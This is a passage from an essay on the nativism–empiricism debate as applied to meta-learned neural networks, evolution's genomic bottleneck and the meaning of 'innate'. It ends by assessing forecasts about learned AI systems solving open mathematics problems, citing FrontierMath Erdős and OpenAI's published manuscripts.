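Kemp and colleagues accept that a learner can't acquire its first bias in this way. In their model, they set a third number, λ, which describes what the learner expects of α before it sees any marbles. They propose adding levels until the knowledge at the top is simple or general enough to be plausibly innate. Their results hardly depend on the value of λ, which suggests that the top level can be quite vague.

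The form of the model is a stronger assumption, because it makes the learner treat the order of the draws as irrelevant from the start. The learner can never discover a stack in which black and white marbles alternate, because a black marble never makes another black one less likely, since (αβ + 1)/(α + 1) is never less than β. No value of α can represent alternation, so this learner would fail in the same way as the monkey whose food keeps moving.

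### Distilling a prior into a network

Hierarchical Bayesian models specify exactly what a learner assumes, but searching through their hypotheses can be very slow. Neural networks are faster and more flexible but usually need more examples. McCoy and Griffiths (2023) tried to combine the two approaches in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*.

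One study used formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule, such as AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. The researchers wrote down a prior that favours languages with short definitions, sampled languages from it and meta-trained a recurrent network on them with MAML, one language at a time. They then tested the network on 56 languages that weren't in its training. It learned from almost as few examples as a Bayesian program built for the purpose, while the same network without meta-training needed about ten times as many. The meta-trained network took at most 2.5 minutes to learn a language, and the Bayesian program took between one minute and seven days.

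The network could also learn from 8.5 million words that English-speaking parents had said to their children, which is too much data for the Bayesian program. Trained on this data, it did better than a standard network on recursion (the nesting of phrases inside phrases) and priming (the tendency to reuse a recent sentence structure).

It is doubtful that the network acquired the intended prior. *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz, 2025) repeated the meta-training with 5,000 languages, favouring simple languages in one version and complex ones in another. If the network learned to prefer whatever was common in training, the two versions should have produced different results, but they didn't. Meta-training on a single well-chosen language, such as the one containing ABC, AABBCC and AAABBBCCC, could help as much as using all 5,000.

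Goodale and colleagues think that meta-training gives the network useful parts, in this case a counter. A similar type of recurrent network that cannot count gained nothing from the same training, which supports their explanation. But they didn't look inside the networks for a counter, so the explanation is still partly a conjecture.

In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) go further and deny that the method distils a Bayesian prior. In Bayesian learning, the prior affects how probable each hypothesis is for as long as learning continues, whereas MAML only sets the network's initial weights. McCoy and Griffiths had trained the network on each test language for 6 to 15 passes through the examples. When Well and colleagues continued to 55 passes, the network began to memorise the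 examples and got worse at predicting new strings.

They also checked how far the network could count, using a language in which some number of As is followed by the same number of Bs. The network has to predict when the string ends.

| Training strings | Most As in any training string | Most As the network handled |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 51 |
| 100 | 9 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 42 |
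| 100,000 | 37 | 45 |

The original evaluation did not reveal this limit because it covered only the 25 most frequent strings. Only about one string in 25,000 in this language is longer than any of them.

The top row is impressive, since a network that had seen at most four As counted to 51. But ten thousand times as much data didn't raise that limit, which suggests that it came from the meta-training. In a related language with equal numbers of As, Bs and Cs, more data raised the limit from 21 to 82. A program with the correct rule would have no limit in either language.

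A starting point for training is still a prior in the broad sense, but its influence fades as training continues, even when the data are unreliable.

### Learning a task by reading it

A network can also adapt to a new task without any change to its weights, if its input includes examples of the task. For example, a network could be trained to predict the next marble in a list, where each list comes from a different bag in the stack. The Bayesian predictions have the lowest average loss, so if α = 0.1 for that stack, a well-trained network that has seen a single black marble should give a probability of about 0.95 that the next one is black. It would appear to learn about each new bag as it reads, even though its weights stay fixed.

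*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) argues on this basis that meta-learned networks can replace Bayesian models in psychology, even when the exact Bayesian calculation is too hard to carry out. *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020) treats MAML as another form of the same inference, with the starting weights as the learned prior. According to Well and colleagues, the proof behind that comparison assumes linear regression and other conditions that don't hold for most networks.

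Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, applied the reading method to tables of data. Their TabPFN is the network that, as an earlier comparison showed, failed to continue a sine wave. During training, a program makes up a mechanism that could produce data, generates a table from it and hides some entries for the network to predict. *From keypoints to classifications*, a study that used TabPFN to screen people for poor posture, describes the result as an approximation to

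P(answer | new row, table) ∝ sum over mechanisms of P(answer | new row, mechanism) × P(table | mechanism) × P(mechanism)

Given a real table it has never seen, the network produces its answers in a single pass, without training on the table.

The last factor, P(mechanism), is the prior, which is how often the generating program makes each mechanism. TabPFN learned its prior from experience, but people wrote the program that supplied the experience. The method turns a designer's assumptions into weights, which is close to building knowledge in. These assumptions are broad, since they concern how tables of any kind might arise, but that doesn't guarantee an advantage over methods without this pretraining. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reports similar performance from the two approaches on medical data.

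### A network that learns to use new words

The most prominent test of whether meta-learning can teach a network to recombine parts comes from Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They wanted to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, and they used made-up words that stand for coloured circles or for operations on them. Suppose "dax" means red, "wif" green and "lug" blue. The learner then sees a few examples:

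- "dax fep" gives red, red, red.
- "wif blicket dax" gives green, red, green.
- "dax kiki lug" gives blue, red.

The word "fep" repeats a colour three times, "blicket" puts one colour on both sides of another, and "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it. Someone who has worked this out can interpret "wif blicket dax kiki lug". The part before "kiki" gives green, red, green, and the swap puts blue in front.

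Lake and Baroni trained an ordinary transformer with 1.4 million weights on 100,000 such puzzles, each with its own randomly generated meanings. The model received the examples and the question as one input, and its weights stayed fixed during testing. They gave the same test to 25 people.

| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that follow the rules exactly | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| The same, for answers longer than any example | 72.5% | 77.8% |

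The match is less surprising than it looks because Lake and Baroni deliberately trained the network to make the mistakes people make, about as often as people make them, by mixing wrong answers into its training data. Their best network scored 100% when it always gave its most probable answer, even though they had kept the rules used in the test out of the training puzzles, and this result is more telling.

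In another experiment, 29 people guessed the meanings of strings of unknown words without seeing any examples. Most gave each word one circle, kept the circles in the order of the words and gave different strings different answers. A network trained on some people's guesses reproduced the most common pattern in 65% of its samples. So a network can learn human biases from human answers, though the result doesn't show how people acquired those biases.

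Lake and Baroni trained a transformer with meta-learning, repeatedly swapping the meanings of SCAN's words so that the network had to take each meaning from the examples it was given. On SCAN's new-verb test, it got 0.22% of the "jump" commands wrong, while the same kind of transformer without meta-learning got 99.27% wrong. This supports the empiricist, because nobody added symbols or special machinery to the network. *Compositional-ARC* (2025) extends the method to puzzles about shapes in grids.

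But the error rate was still 100% when SCAN's commands needed longer outputs than any in training, and when sentences in another test, COGS, had new and more complex structures. Lake and Baroni explain that meta-learning works if it brings a new puzzle inside the distribution of training puzzles, but doesn't help a standard network with puzzles outside it.

### In-context learning

Large language models can do something similar, though nobody set out to train them for it. If a prompt contains a few examples of a task, a model will often handle a new case correctly. Researchers call this in-context learning.

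Training a language model on web text could be described as meta-learning that nobody designed. Each web document has its own subject, names and conventions, and a model predicts the later words better if it picks these up from the earlier ones. Reading a document then corresponds to the inner loop, and training the weights across millions of documents to the outer loop.

Some evidence suggests that priors could be learned. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning in humans and neural networks* describes a network that acquired in-context learning by meta-learning on many tasks. It could handle combinations of colours and animals that were missing from its examples. Like people, it did better when the examples came in blocks than when they were mixed together. This shows that meta-learning can produce in-context learning, but not that language models acquired it the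 same way.

The examples in a prompt may also simply show the model which of its existing skills to use, which is probably how worked sums helped GPT-4 in base 9. Tasks with no close precedent are a better test. ARC puzzles come close to this, and language models without a reasoning stage have done poorly on them. GPT-4 got only 58% on Lake and Baroni's word puzzles, though both the result and the model are old.

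Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, object to the description. They think Lake and Baroni's method is closer to pretraining, because the network never adapts its weights to the new puzzle, and they note that in-context learning in language models works the same way. I think the label matters less than whether the reading procedure works on tasks unlike those it was trained on. The marble-reading network would also have fixed weights, and it would still draw the right conclusion from each new bag.

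### Is the extrapolation problem solved or moved up a level?

Suppose the marble reader trained on a stack where α = 0.1 and now gets a bag from a stack where α = 10. After one black marble, it gives a probability of 0.95 that the next will be black, but the correct probability is 0.55. Training it on many different stacks would fix this, because it could then infer α from the new stack's bags. But its predictions would still depend on the new stack being similar to those it trained on.

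Goodale and Mascarenhas ran this kind of test on the version of Lake and Baroni's network that its makers had called perfectly systematic. The rules in its training puzzles always produced between two and eight circles. The network could learn a new word meaning "repeat *n* times" if *n* was between 2 and 8, though its accuracy fell as *n* grew. It couldn't learn "repeat nine times", or even "repeat once", which means leaving the word as it is.

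They also trained new networks with the length of four left out. These networks couldn't reliably learn "repeat four times", although they had practised with both three and five. A learner with a general idea of repetition would find this easy. The networks seem to have learned a separate rule for each length, which was all their training required.

The network also failed on questions well within its training range. Goodale and Mascarenhas tried 100 random questions under the original rules with every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 of them, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25. On one question, its accuracy was 16% when the new word stood for yellow and 62% when it stood for green. Shuffling the examples in the prompt improved both figures but left a gap.

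One comparison in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) is weaker evidence against the meta-trained network than the paper suggests. The network could answer a question of the form "blue surround blue after blue thrice" but often failed on "red surround blue after blue thrice", which the paper calls a very minor variation. The answer to the first is six blue circles, so a network can get it right even if it gets the order wrong. The answer to the second is blue, blue, blue, red, blue, red, where the order matters. The comparison mostly shows that the first question was a weak test. The paper also reports examples in which the network fails to combine parts reliably.

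The same pattern turns up in the other meta-learners.

| Learner | Tasks in meta-training | What it could do | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake and Baroni's network | Rules that produce 2 to 8 circles | New words under new sets of rules | Repeating once or nine times |
| The same method on SCAN | Commands with shuffled word meanings | "Jump" in new combinations | Longer outputs than in training |
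| McCoy and Griffiths's network | Formal languages with mostly short definitions | New languages from few examples | Counting past about 40 or 50 |
| TabPFN | Artificial tables | New tables | Values beyond the range of the table |

In each case the learner generalized beyond the examples of the new task, but not far beyond the family of tasks. So the problem of generalizing beyond the training data remains, but for families of tasks. Learning the family still helps, because the learner needs far fewer examples of each new task within it, and a family can be much larger than any set of cases. For example, two numbers determine a sine wave, so a network that knows the family needs only a few points to find the rest of the curve.

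A designer can also set up the family of tasks to reward extrapolation. In experiments on formal languages, Goodale and colleagues trained each copy of the network on strings of length 1 to 10 and scored it on strings of length 11 to 20. The outer loop therefore favoured starting weights that led to rules extending beyond the examples. Ordinary training does not favour extrapolation, because it scores the network on the same range as the examples.

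A network can also go beyond its meta-training data if its weights change during the new task. McCoy and Griffiths's network went on to learn English words, which weren't in its meta-training. Lake and Baroni's network couldn't do that, because it has no way to add a symbol to its vocabulary. But further training moves a network away from its starting point, so the starting point helps it less. Finn and colleagues found that extra steps kept improving their sine-wave network, while Well and colleagues found that extra steps on formal languages destroyed much of the benefit.

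Nobody has yet given the new puzzles to people. Goodale and Mascarenhas expect that people who had practised repeating things three and five times would easily manage four, and so do I. But the volunteers in Lake and Baroni's experiment, who spent an average of 23 minutes on the task, also brought whatever evolution had given them and a lifetime of counting, talking and following instructions. That experience covered a far wider range of tasks than 100,000 puzzles about coloured circles.

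## If priors can be learned, what is left of the dispute?

Lake and Baroni's meta-trained network seems to support both sides. When it gets a new puzzle, it is already biased towards treating each word as a colour or an operation, so a few examples are enough. A nativist would say that a learner needs a prior like this. But the network acquired the prior by training on 100,000 earlier puzzles, as an empiricist would hope. Human priors may also come from an earlier process, since natural selection shaped the brain long before any particular person began to learn.

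### Evolution as an outer loop

In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) describes animal behavior as the product of two nested loops, an outer one in which selection shapes the genes that set up the brain across generations, and an inner one in which the animal learns during its lifetime. He thinks selection accounts for most behavior in most animals. A colt can walk within hours of birth. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different length and complexity, and pups raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents.

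Training a neural network from random weights has to do the work of both evolution and individual learning. Zador therefore suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for it as "supervised learning". If he is right, comparing a network's training data with what one child sees and hears is misleading, because the child also benefits from its ancestors' history.

Selection can't simply write a finished brain into the genes. Zador estimates that the human brain has about 10^14 connections, and that it takes about 37 bits to say which of 10^11 neurons a connection leads to. A full list would need

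10^14 × 37 = 3.7 × 10^15 bits

The human genome has about 3 billion letters and can hold at most 6 billion bits, which is about 600,000 times too small to list every connection in the brain. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and its genome could list them all. The human genome can only contain rules for wiring, such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours", which is enough to specify a grid of any size.

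Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck and thinks it may be useful, because rules that have to be short are more likely to be generic, and generic rules are more likely to work in new situations. He points out that the brain areas for sight and hearing are wired in similar ways.

### Networks that work before training

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), including Zador, built an artificial version of this. They used a small "genomic" network to generate the weights of a larger one, in which every unit has a label made of 0s and 1s. The genomic network takes the labels of two units and outputs the strength of the connection between them.

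The researchers trained the larger network briefly on a task, adjusted the genomic network to reproduce the resulting weights, and restarted the larger network from the weights the genomic network generated. They repeated this for 500 rounds, then generated a new network and tested it on new images before it had any training of its own. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Task | Weights in the larger network | Weights in the genomic network | Accuracy before training | Accuracy of an ordinary trained network |
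|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,973 | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 613 | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | 1,369,738 | 14,958 | 76% | 89% |

Unlike MAML's starting weights, these gave the networks a head start but did not make them learn faster. On the photographs, the networks followed the same learning curve as an ordinary network, starting from a later point.

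The results on new tasks were mixed. A genomic network made for digits slightly slowed learning on pictures of clothes, compared with starting from random weights. One made for photographs helped with house numbers as much as copying all the trained weights did, while using 92 times fewer values. The benefit came from the early layers. With only the first layer transferred, the network reached 50% accuracy after about 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 when that layer was copied directly. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights.

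In another test, a simulated cheetah got rewards for moving forward. Uncompressed networks often learned to make it tumble or slide on its back, while networks that started from compressed weights made it run normally and adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by 50%. This fits Zador's idea that a bottleneck removes peculiar solutions that work only in one setting.

*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) describes compression through the genome as "lossless", but it lowered accuracy by 4 to 19 percentage points in these image tests.

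The experiments undermine the empiricist argument that the genome is too small to contain knowledge of particular domains. The genomic network with 1,973 weights holds about 63,000 bits at ordinary precision, roughly a hundred-thousandth of what the human genome could hold. Yet it contains enough about digits for 94% accuracy, and nothing useful about clothes. So a genome too small to list every connection in a brain could still encode knowledge of a specific domain. But recognizing digits is an easy task, and rules that gave a brain the concept of an object might take much more space.

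### What selection passes on

In Shuvaev and colleagues' outer loop, unlike in natural selection, the weights that a network learned in one generation directly changed the genome of the next. This resembles Jean-Baptiste Lamarck's theory that animals pass on characteristics they acquire during life, and the researchers call it "biologically unrealistic". A mouse that learns where an owl hunts does not pass on that knowledge through its genes.

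They argue that the overall result is still similar because of the Baldwin effect. If animals that learn a behaviour quickly have more offspring, selection favours animals born needing to learn less of it. After many generations the behaviour can appear almost without experience, as if the young had inherited what their ancestors learned.

The philosopher Daniel Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, models this without Lamarck's mechanism. He imagines birds that must learn to recognise predators, where each mistake carries a small chance ε of death. A bird that makes *k* mistakes survives childhood with probability

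(1 − ε)^*k*

If each mistake has a 1% chance of killing a bird, a bird that makes 100 mistakes has a 37% chance of surviving, and one that makes 50 has a 61% chance. Genes for faster learning therefore spread, even though birds don't inherit memories of predators.

Grimmer proves that, under certain assumptions, the average genes φ of such a lineage change as follows from one generation to the next:

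new φ = φ + σ² × (slope of log fitness with respect to φ) + random noise

This equation has the same form as the rule for training a network. It has a plus sign because selection raises fitness, while training lowers a loss. The genetic variation σ² acts as the step size, so a more varied population evolves faster. The proof assumes asexual reproduction, genes that vary continuously, and little variation within the group being modelled.

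Although the equations are similar, evolution and language model training learn from very different signals. Training uses the error on every word to adjust every weight, while selection, as Zador notes, depends only on the number of offspring. Grimmer estimates that a human lineage hearing 20,000 words a day for 100,000 years would hear 730 billion words, and compares this with the roughly 300 billion tokens used to train GPT-3. But over those years, or about 4,000 generations, the genes changed only according to who had more children, which must contain far less information about language than the words themselves.

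### What counts as innate?

Whether a learned prior can be innate also depends on what "innate" means, which philosophers define in different ways. The simplest definition is that something is innate if it is not learned. Cain describes nativists as holding that a concept is part of a person's initial state, or develops from it without external input.

On another account, a trait is innate if it develops in much the same way across many environments, which biologists call canalization. Such a trait need not be present at birth, as with adult teeth. Object permanence in chicks is a good example, because it developed even when the objects around them never behaved normally. But this account would also count the belief that water is wet as innate, since almost everyone acquires it whatever their surroundings, even though they presumably learn it.

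The philosopher Richard Samuels proposed that a psychological structure is innate if psychology can't explain how a person acquires it, and the explanation has to come from another science, such as biology. A standard counterexample is an imaginary pill that gives whoever swallows it knowledge of Latin. Psychology couldn't explain how the person acquired this knowledge, but it wouldn't be innate. Samuels therefore adds that the structure must arise in the normal course of development.

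GPT-4 tends to add in base 10. On these accounts, whether that tendency counts as learned or built in depends on whether we start the model's history before or after pretraining.

| Meaning of "innate" | Starting from random weights | Starting from the beginning of a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Not learned | Not innate, because the habit came from text | Innate, because the model has it before it reads anything |
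| Stable across environments | Not innate, because other text would have produced another habit | Partly innate, because telling the model to use base 9 often failed but sixteen examples usually worked |
| Beyond psychological explanation | Not innate, if training is a psychological process | Innate, if psychology starts with the finished weights |

Neither starting point is obviously right. Pretraining resembles evolution because every conversation starts from the same weights, and what the model picks up in one normally disappears when it ends. It resembles childhood because what the model reads changes its weights directly. It also has no bottleneck, since the finished model keeps all its weights. If a company trains its next model on transcripts of the last one's conversations, the process is closer to Lamarck's theory, in which organisms pass on traits they acquire during life, than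 to either.

A better definition of "innate" wouldn't settle the dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Language* points out that the psychologist Michael Tomasello, an empiricist about language, accepts substantial innate constraints on learning it. He differs from nativists in denying that any of these constraints are specific to language.

### Does the dispute dissolve?

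One response is that little is left to dispute. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues in *Evolutionary Nativism and A Priori Knowledge* that present-day empiricists should not object to innate knowledge that evolution produced. Early nativists often held that God put ideas in the mind, which made the ideas hard to explain naturally, but natural selection removes that difficulty. Someone could add that evolution, pretraining and childhood all extract regularities from the world, so it hardly matters which of them supplied a given prior.

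This is right about where the information ultimately comes from, but it stretches the word "learning" too far, as Marcus complains in *5 myths about learning and innateness*. He reports that someone tried to convince him that the structure of the human hand was learned. If everything that selection produced counts as learned, empiricism is true by definition, but psychologists still need to find out whether infants have to learn that objects still exist when hidden.

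Laurence and Margolis think the dispute is still about what the acquisition base contains, however it came about. Even if selection built all of it, nativists and empiricists can disagree about whether it includes structures that serve only one domain. In their earlier paper *In Defense of Nativism*, they argued that neither side should be the default and that the existing evidence favours nativism.

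One of their main arguments is the poverty of the stimulus. If a child's experience fits many possible concepts and the child reliably arrives at the right one, then the child must be contributing something. This is why Margolis and Laurence think Spelke's six systems are too few. But the argument shows only that the child has some suitable bias. To support nativism, it also has to show that no general-purpose bias would be enough, and the networks that learned to recombine words show that it is easy to underestimate what such biases can do.

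Buckner's moderate empiricism fits the same framework and is compatible with learned priors. If a child acquires a strong expectation about objects through a general learning mechanism in the first months of life, the child has a domain-specific prior that is not innate. The same expectation would support nativism if natural selection had produced it.

In *Nativism and empiricism in artificial intelligence* (2024), Robert Long uses a similar definition for AI, calling a system nativist if its initial state has domain-specific features and empiricist if it has only domain-general ones. The answer can therefore change with the choice of system and starting point. A language model is empiricist if we start from its random weights, and nativist if we start from the beginning of a conversation. A newly hatched chick is nativist about hidden objects, although the evolution that produced it started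 with no knowledge of objects. These descriptions are compatible, and many apparent disagreements about whether AI supports nativism arise because people don't state their starting point.

Long also distinguishes whether nativism is the only possible route to human-level AI, which he thinks it clearly isn't, from whether it is the most practical one. In his view, poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments transfer badly to AI systems, which often have far more data than a person, and evolution is a compelling counterexample because it produced human minds without anyone building knowledge in. A nativist can reply that evolution did this by producing brains with innate structure, and that it took what Zador estimates as quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years. Evolution therefore shows that no designer has to supply the structure, but not that a mind can do without it.

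Long sees a practical trade-off between writing structure in by hand and letting a system evolve or learn it, and thinks the past decade favours learning. Grimmer points out that Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* counts against hand-written structure, not against innate structure as such. Simulated evolution could produce innate structure by using large amounts of computation, which is the kind of method Sutton recommends.

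### Findings that would still divide the two sides

Spelke (1998) observed that most people on both sides have treated the dispute as empirical. Both sides now expect innate biases of some kind, so it is hard to find evidence that bears on domain-specific structure in particular.

Raising animals without a particular experience can provide such evidence, as the chick experiments did. Zador cites work on monkeys raised without seeing faces, which preferred faces when they first saw them. A nativist can explain this preference by an innate system for faces, while an empiricist can suggest a general preference for certain arrangements of shapes. Testing the monkeys on objects that share the arrangement but aren't faces would help distinguish these explanations. Researchers can't raise human infants this way, so the evidence about people will stay less direct.

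Comparing networks and children on the same experience would also help. Suppose a network with only general-purpose biases were trained on recordings of one child's experience and learned what that child had learned, including that hidden objects persist. Nativists could then no longer claim that a child's experience is too poor to teach these things. If a wide range of general learners failed on the same recordings and one with a domain-specific mechanism succeeded, empiricists would have a serious problem. In *Do AI Models Challenge the Need for Innate Grammar?*, Millière and Buckner treat the corresponding question about grammar as open.

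The comparison is fair only if the network also gets similar opportunities to act. *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish* criticizes most networks used as models of animals for passively receiving the data researchers choose for them.

Grimmer thinks that ordinary training can't settle the dispute because it assumes empiricism. Engineers choose random weights and a general learning rule, and never compare the outcome with a nativist alternative. He criticises the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on about 100 million words, because that limit leaves no room for anything like evolution. He proposes using an evolutionary amount of data in the outer loop and a child's amount in the inner loop, then testing the resulting model on languages it wasn't trained on.

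Researchers could then examine what the outer loop produced. Starting weights that help only with language would be a nativist solution, and a learning rule that helps equally with music, maps and language would be an empiricist one. Grimmer calls this a neutral testing ground because the simulated environment, rather than the researcher, selects the solution.

But the researcher still chooses the environment. If every task in the outer loop is a language, there will be little pressure to learn a more general prior, whatever happened in human evolution. A neutral test would need a mixture of tasks like the one human ancestors faced, but the proportions of that mixture are as uncertain as the answer to the dispute.

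## How far can learned AI systems be expected to reach?

People on both sides of the dispute have made forecasts about AI, and some are now old enough to check. Most of the new evidence comes from mathematics, because AI systems began to answer open questions there in 2026.

### What Marcus expected in 2018

*Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018) describes the method as a statistical technique that works when examples are plentiful and new cases resemble old ones. Marcus mentioned uses other than classification in a footnote, such as generating images, though people sometimes summarise him as claiming that deep learning can only classify things. His firmest prediction was about commonsense reasoning, to which he thought deep learning had "little to offer". He asked, for example, whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot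 or in the pin.

Chatbots now answer such questions easily, so this prediction was wrong. Marcus also wrote that deep learning had no way to learn a concept from a definition. If someone tells you that a "schmister" is a sister between the ages of 10 and 21, you can work out at once whether you have one. A language model can now do this too, from a one-sentence definition in its prompt.

He was closer to the truth about the remedy, which he thought was to combine networks with symbolic systems. These systems apply explicit rules to symbols, as algebra does. The AI systems that made progress on the open problems described below could use Python, computer algebra and a program that checks proofs. But their designers didn't write mathematical knowledge into the networks, which learned to use these tools.

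### The knowledge-coverage thesis

In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues forecast that reasoning models could reliably automate a field without new science if the training data covered the field well and there was a way to check the answers. They expected steady progress over the next one to two years, including new scientific knowledge in well-covered fields. They described machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" as science fiction. *ARC-AGI-3* repeated the forecast in April and called such machines "well outside our reach".

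Progress in mathematics therefore fits this forecast. Success in a field that the training data barely cover would count against it, but there is no agreed measure of coverage, so a defender can explain any success by saying that the data must have covered the field. Researchers can likewise call any success interpolation if they find the surface afterwards. They could avoid the coverage problem by estimating coverage before the test, for example by counting the papers on each problem.

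Chollet and colleagues also say that human reasoning isn't bound by knowledge in the way these models' reasoning is. This overstates the difference, because people also reason better about familiar subjects, as Wason's card task showed.

### The expectation that scale will close the gap

Other people expect the remaining gaps to close as models grow, train on more data and think for longer. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a remark of this kind that the journalist Kevin Roose made in August 2026. Roose said that almost nobody was taking seriously the possibility that models would advance through every discipline as they had through mathematics. He gave no deadline, so his remark is hard to test.

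In an interview with Scientific American about a model trained for a mathematics competition, an OpenAI researcher described "surprising gains" from letting the model think for hours instead of minutes. But the interview also includes an admission that many of the tasks general intelligence would require are loosely specified and hard to mark as right or wrong. The two camps therefore agree on the difficulty but disagree about whether larger models will overcome it without someone building a checker.

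### Why a checker matters most for hard problems

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical proofs so that a computer can check every step. It lets a system make many bad attempts and keep only the good one. Suppose an attempt is right with probability *p*, and a checker passes every right answer but also passes a fraction *f* of the wrong ones. Then

share of accepted answers that are right = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

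| Chance that an attempt is right | Checker passes no wrong answers | Passes 1 in 1,000 | Passes 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | over 99.9% | 99% |
| 3% | 100% | 97% | 38% |

An error-prone checker is good enough for easy problems. Near the limit of a system's ability, most attempts fail, and the same checker accepts more wrong answers than right ones.

Mathematics also has an enormous literature, and its rules don't change. These advantages make it a favourable case for a learned system, so success there is weak evidence that such systems will succeed in other fields.

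Some mathematical proofs are hard to check. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that it is hard to establish whether OpenAI's proofs of research-level problems are correct without expert review. Formalizing a proof so that software can check it can also take far more work than finding it. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), an OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture about distances between points took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics, while the Lean version took 1.2 million lines. Most of those lines came from a known result that was not yet in Lean's library.

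### Sixty-eight open problems

Companies usually announce only the problems their models solve, so their success rates can't be calculated. Adamczewski and Bloom tried to fix this in *FrontierMath Erdős* with a set of 68 conjectures that were all open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician, chose them from a website he runs on the problems posed by Paul Erdős, and included only those whose solution by a person would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

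Five models got one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. They had no internet access and had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, at a cost of about $10,000 per solution, and the other four models solved none. The researchers then gave Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets, which brought its total to five.

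| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | Unsolved | 0 of 172 | |

Extra attempts seem to help much more with some problems than with others. If Astra's chance of solving the 56 unsolved problems had averaged 2% per attempt, the probability of all 172 attempts failing would have been only about 3%. Its real chance was probably lower, so solving them by repeating the same procedure would have taken many attempts.

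A different procedure or model did better. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) page lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October, whether or not AI was involved. OpenAI's release that month accounts for many of them. This is the best evidence here that the gap closes with scale, though OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much of the gain came from the model and how much from the computation used.

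The solutions could not have been in the training data, but a model may have read a proof of a closely related result. The First Proof project, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe, partly guards against this by using problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research without publishing the proofs. In its second round, four AI systems submitted 39 proofs, and experts passed at least one proof for 7 of the 10 problems.

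### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company posed about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. If each family answers one problem, the published results cover about 9% of the problems. This isn't a success rate in Epoch's sense, because OpenAI chose both the problems and which results to publish.

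The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question in theoretical computer science, and the statement that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros where the real part of its input exceeds 7/8. The second claim is much weaker than the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2, but it would still be striking if true.

Checking has been slower than publication:

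- About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*.
- OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. A sign error had invalidated one argument and two papers built on it. The company also revised 14 others.
- The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his area, found seven relevant, and found that only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

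The three withdrawals among the 722 papers don't establish an error rate, because experts had read few of the papers by then. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some to have serious errors. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

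A Lean proof establishes that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but a person still has to check that the statement means what the paper claims and judge whether the result is new or interesting.

### Is a new proof a recombination or a new concept?

A proof in Lean applies a fixed set of rules to definitions and a few axioms, so in one sense every proof is a recombination, like Hume's golden mountain, which combines the familiar ideas of gold and a mountain. This sense is too broad to help determine whether a system can go beyond the concepts it has learned. Finding the right combination among an astronomical number of wrong ones can require a new idea, and mathematicians usually mean something more specific by a new concept.

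Compression offers a possible test, in the spirit of Freeborn's criterion for finding structure. Let *L*(*C*) be the length of the definition of a concept *C*, and *L*(proof | *C*) the length of a proof that may use it. The concept earns its place if

*L*(*C*) + sum over proofs of *L*(proof | *C*) < sum over proofs of *L*(proof)

"Prime number" easily meets this standard, because without the term mathematicians would have to spell out its definition in thousands of proofs. A single proof can hardly show that a system has formed an important new concept, because the concept must also be used in later proofs to count as important.

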